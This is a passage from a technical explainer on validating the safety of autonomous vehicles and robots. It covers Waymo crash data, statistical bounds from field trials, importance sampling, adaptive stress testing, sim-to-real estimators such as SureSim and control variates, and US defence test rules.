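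The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It studied about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, but in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

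There is not yet enough data to settle the question about deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit and killed by another car. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the death counts because the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that were someone else's fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

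Some critics also dispute the comparison with human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their objection that the human average includes people driving old cars without automatic emergency braking, so the difference may be due more to that feature than to the driving software. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which compared its cars with recent human-driven models and still found 90% fewer injury claims. This answers much of the criticism, though Waymo took part in the research.

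The comparison leaves out freeways, pools several years of software, and covers five areas, none of which has much snow. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than average drivers on these city streets, but much weaker evidence of how safe a new software version would be in a snowy city.

### What weakens field evidence

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the test. Engineers who find a fault during a trial usually want to fix it, and the fixed vehicle has a different *p*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. If the ground vehicle gets new software after every 30 crossings, engineers who follow this rule strictly can never claim a failure rate below about 10%. They can get a tighter bound by pooling results across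 versions, but then they have to argue that no update made the vehicle worse.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the vehicle makes 300 crossings, ten in each of 30 valleys, and that within each valley it either always succeeds or always fails. The engineers have then effectively run only 30 trials, so the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat both the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure immediately follows another as unknown. Allowing for the second unknown can greatly change the number of tests needed. If a vehicle fails on 1% of crossings overall but has a 90% chance of failing again after each failure, its failures come in runs of ten on average. These runs start only about once in 1,000 crossings, so engineers would need nearly 3,000 successes in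 a row to rule out this pattern of failures.

A third weakness is that test sites are often easier than the places where the robot will work. Suppose the vehicle fails on 0.1% of dry crossings and 10% of wet ones, and a fifth of its working routes are wet. Its failure rate in use is about 2%. If the engineers test only on dry ground, the vehicle has a 74% chance of completing 299 crossings without a failure, and they would probably conclude that *p* is below 1%. Testing at familiar sites, such as the well-used ditches on a test range, can mislead engineers in the same way.

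Interventions by safety staff also make failures hard to count in field trials. If a crew member stops the vehicle 2 m from a ditch, nobody knows whether it would have stopped by itself. Counting every intervention as a failure overstates the failure rate, but counting none leaves out the most important failures. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention, though the field result then depends partly on a simulator. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive.

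Interventions may become less frequent because crews have grown more trusting or moved to easier roads, so a falling number is not a reliable sign of safety. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) modelled the trend in interventions over 51 months of Waymo's road tests and found such models potentially useful for planning tests. A later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), argues against using the trend to support safety claims.

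### Ultra-reliable software and the Bayesian reply

The statistical problem is older than driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

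One possible approach was to fix faults as they appeared, measure how quickly the software improved, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.077% after its sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

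Faster testing helps only some systems. A program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could complete the necessary tests in 1.32 years. Flight-control software already handles about ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing at that rate would save no time. Testers must also check each answer, which can take longer than running the program. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, but that this made it more important to ask whether the simulated test set-up and its way of judging answers could be trusted.

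The ground vehicle's target of one accident in 10,000 crossings is far less demanding than one in a billion, but field trials alone still cannot show that the vehicle meets it. Statisticians have tried to reduce the number of trials needed by using what engineers already know about a system. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about *p* before the test, and updates it with the results. With few or no failures in the data, the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior, and the assessor may have no good reason to choose one prior over another.

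Zhao and colleagues reduce this difficulty with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%", and the method finds the prior consistent with that belief which gives the most pessimistic answer. Write ε for the engineers' goal, here 0.1%, and θ for their prior confidence that the vehicle meets it. After *n* successes without a failure, their confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a less demanding limit *p* is at least

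θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

This describes the worst case. If the vehicle meets the goal, it only just does so. If it misses the goal, its failure rate is just above *p*, because a vehicle with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the test. For 95% confidence in a limit of 1%, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence in the 0.1% goal | Crossings needed without a failure |
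|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

An assessor with only 50% prior confidence needs more crossings than the 299 in the classical calculation. However, classical 95% confidence means that a vehicle with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20, whereas Bayesian 95% confidence is the assessor's probability that the failure rate is within the limit.

The savings depend on having good grounds for the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could verify a simple safety monitor by conventional methods, or look at how similar systems performed. They also allow simulated tests as grounds for a higher prior. But if the simulator leaves out a condition such as mud, the engineers may become overconfident and run too few field trials. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

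Poor records can cause overconfidence too. A log might show that the vehicle's safety monitor made four mistakes, but not whether the vehicle stopped unnecessarily or failed to stop for a person. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such incomplete data can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation lets engineers test a rare situation without waiting for it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal crashes that only the software would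 cause, because every case came from human driving.

Even a simulator may be too slow for engineers to estimate how often their own vehicle fails by drawing crossings at random. If the simulated failure rate is 1 in 100,000, they need about 10 million crossings to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of that rate. At 1,000 crossings a day, that takes 27 years.

*Importance sampling* reduces the work by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than they are in the model of normal use, and then correcting for the change. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) their probability in the altered simulation. The engineers run *N* crossings with conditions drawn from *q*, and estimate the failure rate as

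*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *w*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

*I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the crossing fails and 0 if it succeeds. The weight *w* makes a failure count for less if the engineers made its conditions more common. On average, the estimate equals the failure rate under *f*, because the *q* in the weight cancels the *q* used to draw the conditions:

Σ *q*(*x*) *I*(*x*) *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*) *I*(*x*)

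Suppose the simulated vehicle fails only when fog hides a ditch. This happens on 1 crossing in 10,000, and the vehicle then fails 10% of the time, so its true simulated failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The engineers put a foggy ditch into half of all crossings. Each failure there has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In a day's 1,000 crossings they might see 50 failures, which gives

*p̂* = 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

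The estimate has a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary random simulation would take 14 years to do as well.

The method depends on knowing roughly which conditions cause failures. Crossings without a foggy ditch are now half as common, so each has a weight of about 2. If the vehicle failed on just one of them, the estimate would jump to about 200 times its previous value. If the engineers gave some dangerous condition no chance of appearing, the estimate would leave out its failures without warning. The cross-entropy method helps choose *q* by repeatedly running a batch of simulations and making the conditions in the worst runs more common.

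### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers may not know which conditions to make more common, particularly when a failure requires several small events in a certain order. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for such sequences. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) defines the aim as finding the most likely path from a starting state to a failure. In the notation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the problem is to

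maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *sₜ*, *aₜ*), subject to *sₜ* ∈ *E*

Here *s* is the state of the simulation and *E* is the set of failure states. The symbol *a*, which earlier stood for an action of the robot, now stands for a disturbance to the environment or the sensors, chosen by a search program called the solver.

For a vehicle that is approaching a cow, the search works like this:

1. The solver resets the simulator to the starting state.
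2. It chooses a disturbance for the next second, for example that the cow walks forward and the laser scanner reads 1 m too far.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the vehicle's software reacts.
4. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
5. The solver repeats steps 2 to 4 until the vehicle hits the cow or time runs out.
6. It scores the run, with a higher score for a failure and for more probable disturbances, and uses the score to choose better disturbances in the next run.

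The solver learns by trial and error and needs no information about how the vehicle's software works. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) mentions Monte Carlo tree search as one suitable method. It builds a branching tree of possible choices and spends more runs on the promising branches. Choosing one of six disturbances each second gives 3.7 million billion possible sequences in 20 seconds, which is too many to test them all.

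To see why the probabilities matter, suppose that in each second the cow stands still with probability 0.90, walks towards the vehicle's path with probability 0.09, or runs towards it with probability 0.01. The scanner measures the distance correctly with probability 0.95 and overestimates it with probability 0.05. The solver finds two ways a collision can happen within three seconds.

| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
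|---|---|---|
| The cow runs for three seconds and the scanner is right | 0.01³ × 0.95³ | 0.00000086 |
| The cow walks for three seconds and the scanner is wrong in the second one | 0.09³ × 0.05 × 0.95² | 0.000033 |

The second sequence is 38 times as likely, so it gets the higher score. It is also more useful to the engineers, who may not be able to do much about a charging cow but can make the software check one odd scanner reading against the readings before and after it.

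*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that the same disturbances always produce the same result because the solver controls everything that would otherwise be random. Engineers can therefore replay a failure exactly, fix the software, and test it against the same disturbances. They can also count near misses as failures, as in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), to find weaknesses before a simulated crash occurs.

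Like the guided searches described earlier, adaptive stress testing doesn't give a failure rate or show that no faults remain. The probability in the table is for one sequence of events, while the failure rate includes every sequence that ends in failure and depends on how often the vehicle meets a cow. To estimate the rate, engineers can use the failures the search finds to choose *q* for importance sampling.

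### Errors that survive the search

Both methods search the simulated world, and neither corrects it. Suppose importance sampling puts the vehicle's failure rate at 1 in 100,000, but the simulator leaves out mud on the scanner and other hazards that add another 1 in 10,000. The real failure rate is

1/100,000 + 10/100,000 = 11/100,000

The estimate is eleven times too low, but its standard error doesn't reflect this. With 1,000 crossings, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000, and with 100,000 crossings it narrows to 0.97 to 1.03. Extra runs make the engineers more certain of the wrong number, much as extra measurements did in O'Hagan's machine example. Importance sampling can't correct this, because the missing hazards have a probability of zero in *f* as well as in *q*.

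Adaptive stress testing may rank failures in the wrong order if the simulator's probabilities are wrong. For example, the simulator might always assume a 5% chance of a wrong scanner reading, when real scanners give wrong readings 20% of the time in rain. The solver can also produce false alarms, because it gets a high score even for a collision caused by a bug in a simulated cow. Engineers need to check the most important failures physically, perhaps with a foam cow on a test range.

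Field trials are unlikely to expose the error in the simulator's rate directly. If the real failure rate were 11 in 100,000, the vehicle would have a 97% chance of completing 299 crossings without a failure. The engineers would then have shown only that the rate is below 1%, which is consistent with both the simulator's 1 in 100,000 and the real 11 in 100,000.

The trials can still reveal conditions that the simulator lacks, because a dangerous condition is often much more common than the failures it causes. If mud covers the scanner on one crossing in 100, and the vehicle fails on one in 100 of those, mud adds 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate. The 299 crossings would probably include no failure from mud, but they have a 95% chance of including at least one muddy scanner. Engineers could notice the mud in the recordings, add it to the simulator and run the search again before combining the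 field and simulated results in a single estimate. A hazard that appears only once in 10,000 crossings, and causes a failure every time, would probably not occur during the trials.

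## Combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones

Suppose the ground vehicle succeeds in 30 of 50 field crossings and in 720 of 1,000 simulated ones. If engineers pool all 1,050 results, they get a success rate of 71%, almost the same as the simulator's 72%, because the simulated crossings outnumber the real ones by twenty to one. Any error in the simulator carries over into the pooled figure. The field crossings alone give 60%, with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. A better method uses the field crossings to measure the simulator's average error, then corrects the simulated success rate by that amount.

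### Correcting the simulator's average

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for cases where researchers have a few reliable measurements and many cheap predictions. For example, people can classify a small number of galaxy images, a computer program can classify the rest, and researchers can use the human labels to correct for the program's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the method to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and named their version SureSim. It works like this:

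1. Engineers draw *n* situations at random from the operating conditions and run each one both physically and in simulation.
2. They draw *N* more situations at random and run them only in simulation.
3. They average the real-minus-simulated differences from the pairs.
4. They add this average to the average of the extra simulations.

Write *Y* for a physical result and *f* for a simulated one, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The estimate of the real success rate is

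(1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *fᵢ*) + (1/*N*) Σ *fⱼ*

where the first sum covers the pairs and the second covers the extra simulations. On average, the first term equals the real success rate minus the simulated one, and the second equals the simulated one. The simulated rate cancels, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is bad. A bad simulator only makes it less precise. The variance of the estimate is approximately

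Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*

and the standard error is its square root.

The simulator's error cancels only if the routes for the paired trials are sampled at random. Suppose the simulator overestimates success by 30 points on steep slopes, which make up a fifth of the routes, and is accurate everywhere else. Its average error is then 6 points. If the crew avoids steep slopes in the field for safety, the paired trials will show no simulator error, and the final estimate will be 6 points too high.

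Engineers must also build the simulated situations the same way for the pairs and the extra simulations. If a simulated slope matches its physical counterpart poorly, the estimate loses precision. But if engineers survey the paired slopes carefully and use a program to generate the others, the generated slopes may be easier or harder on average. The two simulated averages will then no longer cancel, which will bias the estimate.

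### What 1,000 simulations add to 50 field crossings

The engineers also simulate the 50 field crossings, and the simulated vehicle succeeds in 35 of them.

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 27 | 3 |
| Real failure | 8 | 12 |

The average difference is (3 − 8)/50, or −10 points. Since the extra simulations gave 72%, the corrected estimate is 62%.

Real and simulated results differ in 11 of the 50 pairs, so the variance of the differences is 11/50 − 0.1², or 0.21. The variance of the extra simulated results is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. The standard error is

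√(0.21/50 + 0.20/1,000) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 points.

This standard error is only slightly lower than the 6.9 points from the field crossings alone. Four or five more field crossings would have helped as much as the 1,000 simulations. Even unlimited simulations would only reduce the standard error to 6.5 points, because the first term depends on the number of pairs.

The improvement is small even though simulation and reality agree in 78% of pairs. With success rates of 60% and 70%, they would agree in 54% of pairs by chance. The method helps only to the extent that the differences vary less than the real results, and here the variance is 0.21 for the differences and 0.24 for the real results. For 50 field crossings to be as informative as 200, the variance of the differences would have to be about 0.06, which means agreement in about 94% of pairs.

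The simulations may still be good value. At the invented prices given earlier, 1,000 of them cost $5,000, while four or five field crossings cost $120,000 to $150,000. These figures leave out the cost of building the simulator.

### SureSim's trials with a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka Panda robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they took more than 2,100 similar objects from an existing library. They tested two control programs. Diffusion Policy had learned from 200 demonstrations how to pick up a tomato, and π₀ was a general-purpose program they had trained further on seven objects. Each attempt scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

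To make each pair of real and simulated runs agree, the researchers used the same random seed for both, because the programs make some of their choices at random. They also ran 20 simulations for each physical starting position, with the object placed at slightly different points within a 2 cm square, and averaged the scores.

Each evaluation used 60 paired trials, and the results are averages over 100 random selections from the physical data. For Diffusion Policy, each trial tested an object at five starting positions, so 60 trials required 300 physical attempts.

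| Program and setting | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, moderate correlation | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, low correlation | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For Diffusion Policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances suggest the saving could have reached 48% with unlimited simulations. The measured saving was smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials. Such intervals are wider for differences, which can range from −1 to 1, than for scores between 0 and 1.

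In the low-correlation setting, the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. This setting used the same robot and simulator as the moderate one but left out the hardest of four starting positions. The real robot then almost never failed, and subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance of its results. A simulator that reduces the number of physical trials needed for a mix of easy and hard situations may therefore not do so for easy ones alone.

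The extra objects are a weakness in the experiment. Badithela and colleagues would have preferred to take all their objects from one large collection of real items with matching 3D models, but no such collection exists. In the moderate setting, π₀'s average simulated score was 0.820 on the physical objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The difference could be chance, but if the library objects were harder, the two simulated averages would not cancel out in the corrected estimate. That estimate is about 0.78, while the real robot averaged 0.825. The experiments are therefore better evidence that SureSim narrows confidence intervals than that its estimates were accurate.

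### Control variates

SureSim subtracts the whole simulated result from each real one. For the 50 crossings, this adds almost as much variation as it removes, and the engineers would do better to subtract only part of it. An older statistical technique, *control variates*, does this with a weight β:

(1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − β*fᵢ*) + (1/*N*) Σ β*fⱼ*

Setting β to 1 gives the estimate used above, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight:

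β = [*N*/(*N* + *n*)] × Cov(*Y*, *f*)/Var(*f*)

With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*Y*)/*n*] × [1 − ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)]

Here Cov(*Y*, *f*) is the covariance, which measures how much real and simulated results vary together, and ρ is their correlation. Because the formula squares ρ, moderate correlations help little. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by at most 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 by at most 81%.

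In the 50 paired crossings, ρ is 0.53 and the best weight is 0.54. The estimate becomes 0.60 + 0.54 × (0.72 − 0.70), or 61%, with a standard error of 5.9 points. Without simulation, the same precision would require about 69 field crossings.

This ρ compares the outcomes of one robot in many situations, whereas many simulator studies report the correlation between simulated and physical success rates across several control programs. *Physical AI* also draws this distinction. For example, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 across programs. These correlations are good evidence that the simulator can compare programs, but they don't show how many physical trials the simulator would save in estimating one program's success rate.

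Luo and colleagues applied control variates to a self-driving car, using a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle in 138 intersection scenes with both real and simulated results, and in 781 with simulated results only. Simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, and control variates reduced the variance of the estimated average distance by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real scenes for the same precision. With 781 extra scenes, even a perfect simulator could reduce the variance by only 85%, so more simulations would have helped.

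The correlation was probably so high partly because the simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the same drive. The result also concerns an average distance, which is not a direct measure of how often the car would crash.

On a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between real and simulated errors in following speed commands. With 200 pairs of real and simulated trials and 400 extra simulations, control variates reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used some of the pairs to train a program that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real errors, but the variance fell by only about 6% because the training pairs could no longer be used for the estimate. Luo and colleagues equate this improvement with 38% more physical tests, but that figure leaves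 out the training pairs. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

Control variates also give a weaker guarantee than SureSim. Engineers must estimate the variances and the correlation from the same few pairs, and if those estimates are inaccurate, a stated 90% interval may contain the true value less than 90% of the time. Badithela and colleagues tested this by treating one simulator setting as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. Their results suggest control-variate intervals can become less reliable as engineers add simulations.

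### Extensions from 2026

Engineers often have useful data that they can't pair, such as trials of last year's software. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) use such data to train a program that predicts the real result from a description of the situation, such as a camera image. They then treat its predictions like simulated results and correct them with physical trials of the current robot.

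The researchers tested X4Val on a robot arm stacking blocks, with 100 physical trials and 5,000 simulated ones. The simulated trials used a separately trained control program, but both this program and the one on the physical robot had trouble when blocks were far apart. The researchers also photographed 200 block arrangements without running the robot. X4Val consistently reduced the variance of the estimated success rate.

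The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a driving experiment that combined 200 tests of the newest software with 5,000 tests of five earlier versions. The "real" results in that experiment came from a closed-loop simulator, so the figure may not carry over to the road. In another driving experiment, data from the United States reduced the variance of a path-planning error in Germany by 15–20%.

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a limited number of paired physical trials with simulations in scenes reconstructed from real ones. They apply this method to delicate tasks such as fitting a block into a matching slot.

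In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) use the simulator to weight each physical trial. Before each trial, they place an imaginary bet on whether the result will be above or below the running average. Trials with larger bets get more weight in the final average. Unequal weights can bias that average, and Mahboob and colleagues prove that the method beats a plain average only when the reduction in variance exceeds the square of the bias.

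*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines this approach with confidence intervals that stay valid no matter when testing stops. An ordinary 95% interval requires engineers to fix the number of trials in advance. If they check the result after every crossing and stop as soon as it looks good, the interval will miss the true success rate more than 5% of the time.

These papers extend the method to new kinds of data and tests, but none repeats SureSim's experiment to see whether the 20–25% saving holds for other robots.

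### What the guarantee leaves out

SureSim's confidence interval covers the average performance of one version of a robot over the kinds of situations from which engineers drew the trials. If they ran all the pairs of real and simulated trials in dry weather, adding a million simulated crossings in rain doesn't extend the interval to wet weather, because they have no pairs with which to measure the simulator's error in rain. X4Val has the same limit. Data from other places can help train its prediction program, but the situations in the final estimate must come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

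An average also hides rare disasters. If each crossing scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, a robot that rolls over onto a bystander gets the same score as one that gets stuck in a bog. Luo and colleagues say that their method may not fully capture safety concerns for this reason, and suggest extending it to measures of the worst outcomes.

Pairs can't reveal rare simulator errors either. If simulation and reality agree in all 50 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 5.8% of crossings, at 95% confidence. The approximate formula misses this uncertainty. Because the measured variance of the differences is zero, the formula gives a standard error that depends only on the number of extra simulations and shrinks toward zero as more are run. The pairs therefore can't show that the simulator is accurate enough to confirm that a vehicle meets a requirement of fewer than one serious accident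 in 10,000 crossings. Engineers still need the methods for rare failures described earlier, along with their assumptions.

A change to the agent's software can also make the correction wrong because the simulator's error may differ for the new version, as with regression tests. If the simulator overestimated the old version's success rate by 10 percentage points and the new version's by 25, engineers who reused the old correction would overestimate the new version's rate by 15 points. Engineers can train a prediction program on old results, as X4Val does, but they need new physical trials to correct its predictions.

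### Choosing which physical trials to run

SureSim chooses the situations for physical trials at random. Badithela and colleagues suggest that engineers could save more trials by concentrating on situations where simulation and reality differ most. To do this without distorting the estimate, they have to record how likely each situation was to be chosen. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an estimate of this kind, which for *M* simulated situations is

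(1/*M*) Σ [*fᵢ* + (*Yᵢ* − *fᵢ*) ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Here πᵢ is the probability of choosing situation *i* for a physical trial, and ξᵢ is 1 if the engineers choose it and 0 if they don't. Dividing by πᵢ gives a difference less weight if its situation was likely to be chosen.

Suppose the engineers simulate 1,000 crossings, 750 on firm ground and 250 on wet clay, and can afford 40 field crossings. Simulation and reality disagree in 4% of crossings on firm ground and 36% on clay, equally often in each direction. A random choice would give about 30 crossings on firm ground and 10 on clay, and the standard error of the correction would be

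√[(0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.36)/40] ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points.

If the engineers run 20 crossings on each kind of ground, the standard error falls to 4.7 points. They would need 53 randomly chosen crossings to match that. Each difference on firm ground then has a weight of 750/20, or 37.5, and each difference on clay has a weight of 250/20, or 12.5.

The engineers don't know these rates of disagreement in advance, but they can use simulation to identify where disagreement is likely, such as the conditions mentioned earlier where the simulated vehicle's behaviour changes abruptly, and slopes where two simulators disagree. If they guess wrong, and the disagreement is 36% on firm ground and 4% on clay, the estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is 10.1 points, compared with 8.4 for a random choice.

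Simulation can also help select physical tests that are likely to produce failures, with weights like those used in importance sampling. This works badly if the simulated vehicle behaves very differently from the real one. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) warns that relying on a single vehicle model is risky for this reason, and combines several models.

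Engineers may want to know where a robot fails as well as how often. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, use a statistical model of the robot's scores to choose trials for this purpose. After 30 random trials, the model predicts a score and its uncertainty for every untested situation. They run the next trial in the situation that would be most informative for the model, and update the model after each trial.

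To test the method, the researchers ran a robot arm in all 2,331 possible situations across three tasks, varying the object's position, the table height and the camera's viewpoint. They then compared how quickly different ways of choosing trials would have reproduced the full results. Their method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the accuracy of 100 random ones.

The model learned only from physical trials, but engineers could start it from simulated results and have it learn how physical results differ from them, much as Kennedy and O'Hagan do with their discrepancy term. The saving in physical trials might be smaller for an outdoor robot. On the tabletop, the effects of changing several factors roughly added up, which made untested combinations easier to predict. But for the ground vehicle, sensor delay and rough ground together caused far more failures than the sum of their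 separate effects.

If engineers run physical trials only in conditions where the simulated vehicle failed, the results can confirm faults but, like those of the guided searches described earlier, can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Engineers should therefore choose some of the field trials at random, perhaps 10 of the 40. These random trials may also include conditions that the simulator lacks.

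## What United States defence rules require of simulation and live tests

American law requires field trials of new weapons in the largest programmes, but doesn't say how many. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which dates from 1989, limits manufacturers to a low initial rate of production until operational testing is complete. Operational testing means trying equipment in the field, under realistic combat conditions, with ordinary military users. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or documents such as design specifications doesn't count.

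If testers ran the ground vehicle through 10,000 simulated crossings and one real one, their assessment would not rest "exclusively" on simulation. The main safeguard against relying too heavily on simulation is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently. Under section 4171, the Director must approve the test plan in writing and decide how many vehicles the testers get. After the tests, the Director reports whether they were adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The department can't make its final decision on full production until Congress has that report. The manufacturer's employees can take part in the tests only by doing work they would also do when the system is in combat.

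The law allows the department to use a system in operations before the final production decision, but the Director must then report on the tests as soon as practicable.

### Large programmes and cheap drones

Whether a robot falls under section 4171 depends mostly on how much its programme costs. The production rule covers major programmes that buy large weapon systems, some of their major subprogrammes, and missile defence. A programme counts as major if it exceeds cost thresholds or the Secretary of Defense or the Director designates it, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that monitors government spending. The thresholds are hundreds of millions of dollars for development or billions for purchases.

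Most cheap drones therefore fall outside the rule. An order for 10,000 drones at $5,000 each comes to $50 million. But the thresholds apply to the whole programme, so a cheap model could qualify if the military bought enough of them.

Programmes can also take a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asks in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) whether the law should explicitly require the Director to oversee these programmes. In February 2026 the Director's office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use the faster route to avoid legally required tests.

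The department's rules cover more systems than the statute does. Its two manuals on operational testing, 5000.101 for autonomous systems and 5000.102 for simulation, apply to every standard way of buying equipment. A cheap drone could therefore fall outside the statute and still need a validated simulator if testers wanted to use simulated results in place of live data that its evaluation required. The Director's office reviews such work only for programmes on its oversight list, and the armed services review the rest themselves.

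### From intended use to runs for record

The general rule comes from the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61, under which a simulation that supports a decision needs accreditation for a specific intended use. Manual 5000.102 from the Department of Defense turns this into a procedure for operational tests. For the ground vehicle, it would work like this:

1. The testers state the intended use, for instance to estimate how often the vehicle climbs clay slopes of up to 15°.
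2. The operational test agency of the armed service concerned sets the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. It might require the average error in simulated wheel slip to be below 3 percentage points.
3. The testers plan how to collect live data. They list the conditions they will vary, and also any important ones that they won't vary or that the simulator lacks.
4. They run live and simulated trials in matching conditions and compare the results statistically.
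5. The agency decides whether to accredit the simulator. It can do so only for conditions in which validation is complete.
6. The testers make the *runs for record*, the simulated trials whose results go into the official evaluation.

For programmes on the oversight list, the Director's office must receive the validation plan at least 30 days in advance. Only the Director can allow runs for record without prior accreditation. A simulator that passed review for an earlier project needs a new one because its intended use has changed.

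Setting the criteria first makes it harder to accept a disappointing simulator later because the schedule is tight. The testers also have to justify the number of live trials. The manual suggests a power analysis, which calculates how many trials give a good chance of detecting an error that matters. Suppose the difference between real and simulated slip varies from climb to climb with a standard deviation σ of 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average error *d* of 3 points, using the usual 5% significance level, the testers need about

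*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/*d*]² = (2.8 × 6/3)² ≈ 32 climbs.

With only ten climbs, they would miss an error of that size about two times in three.

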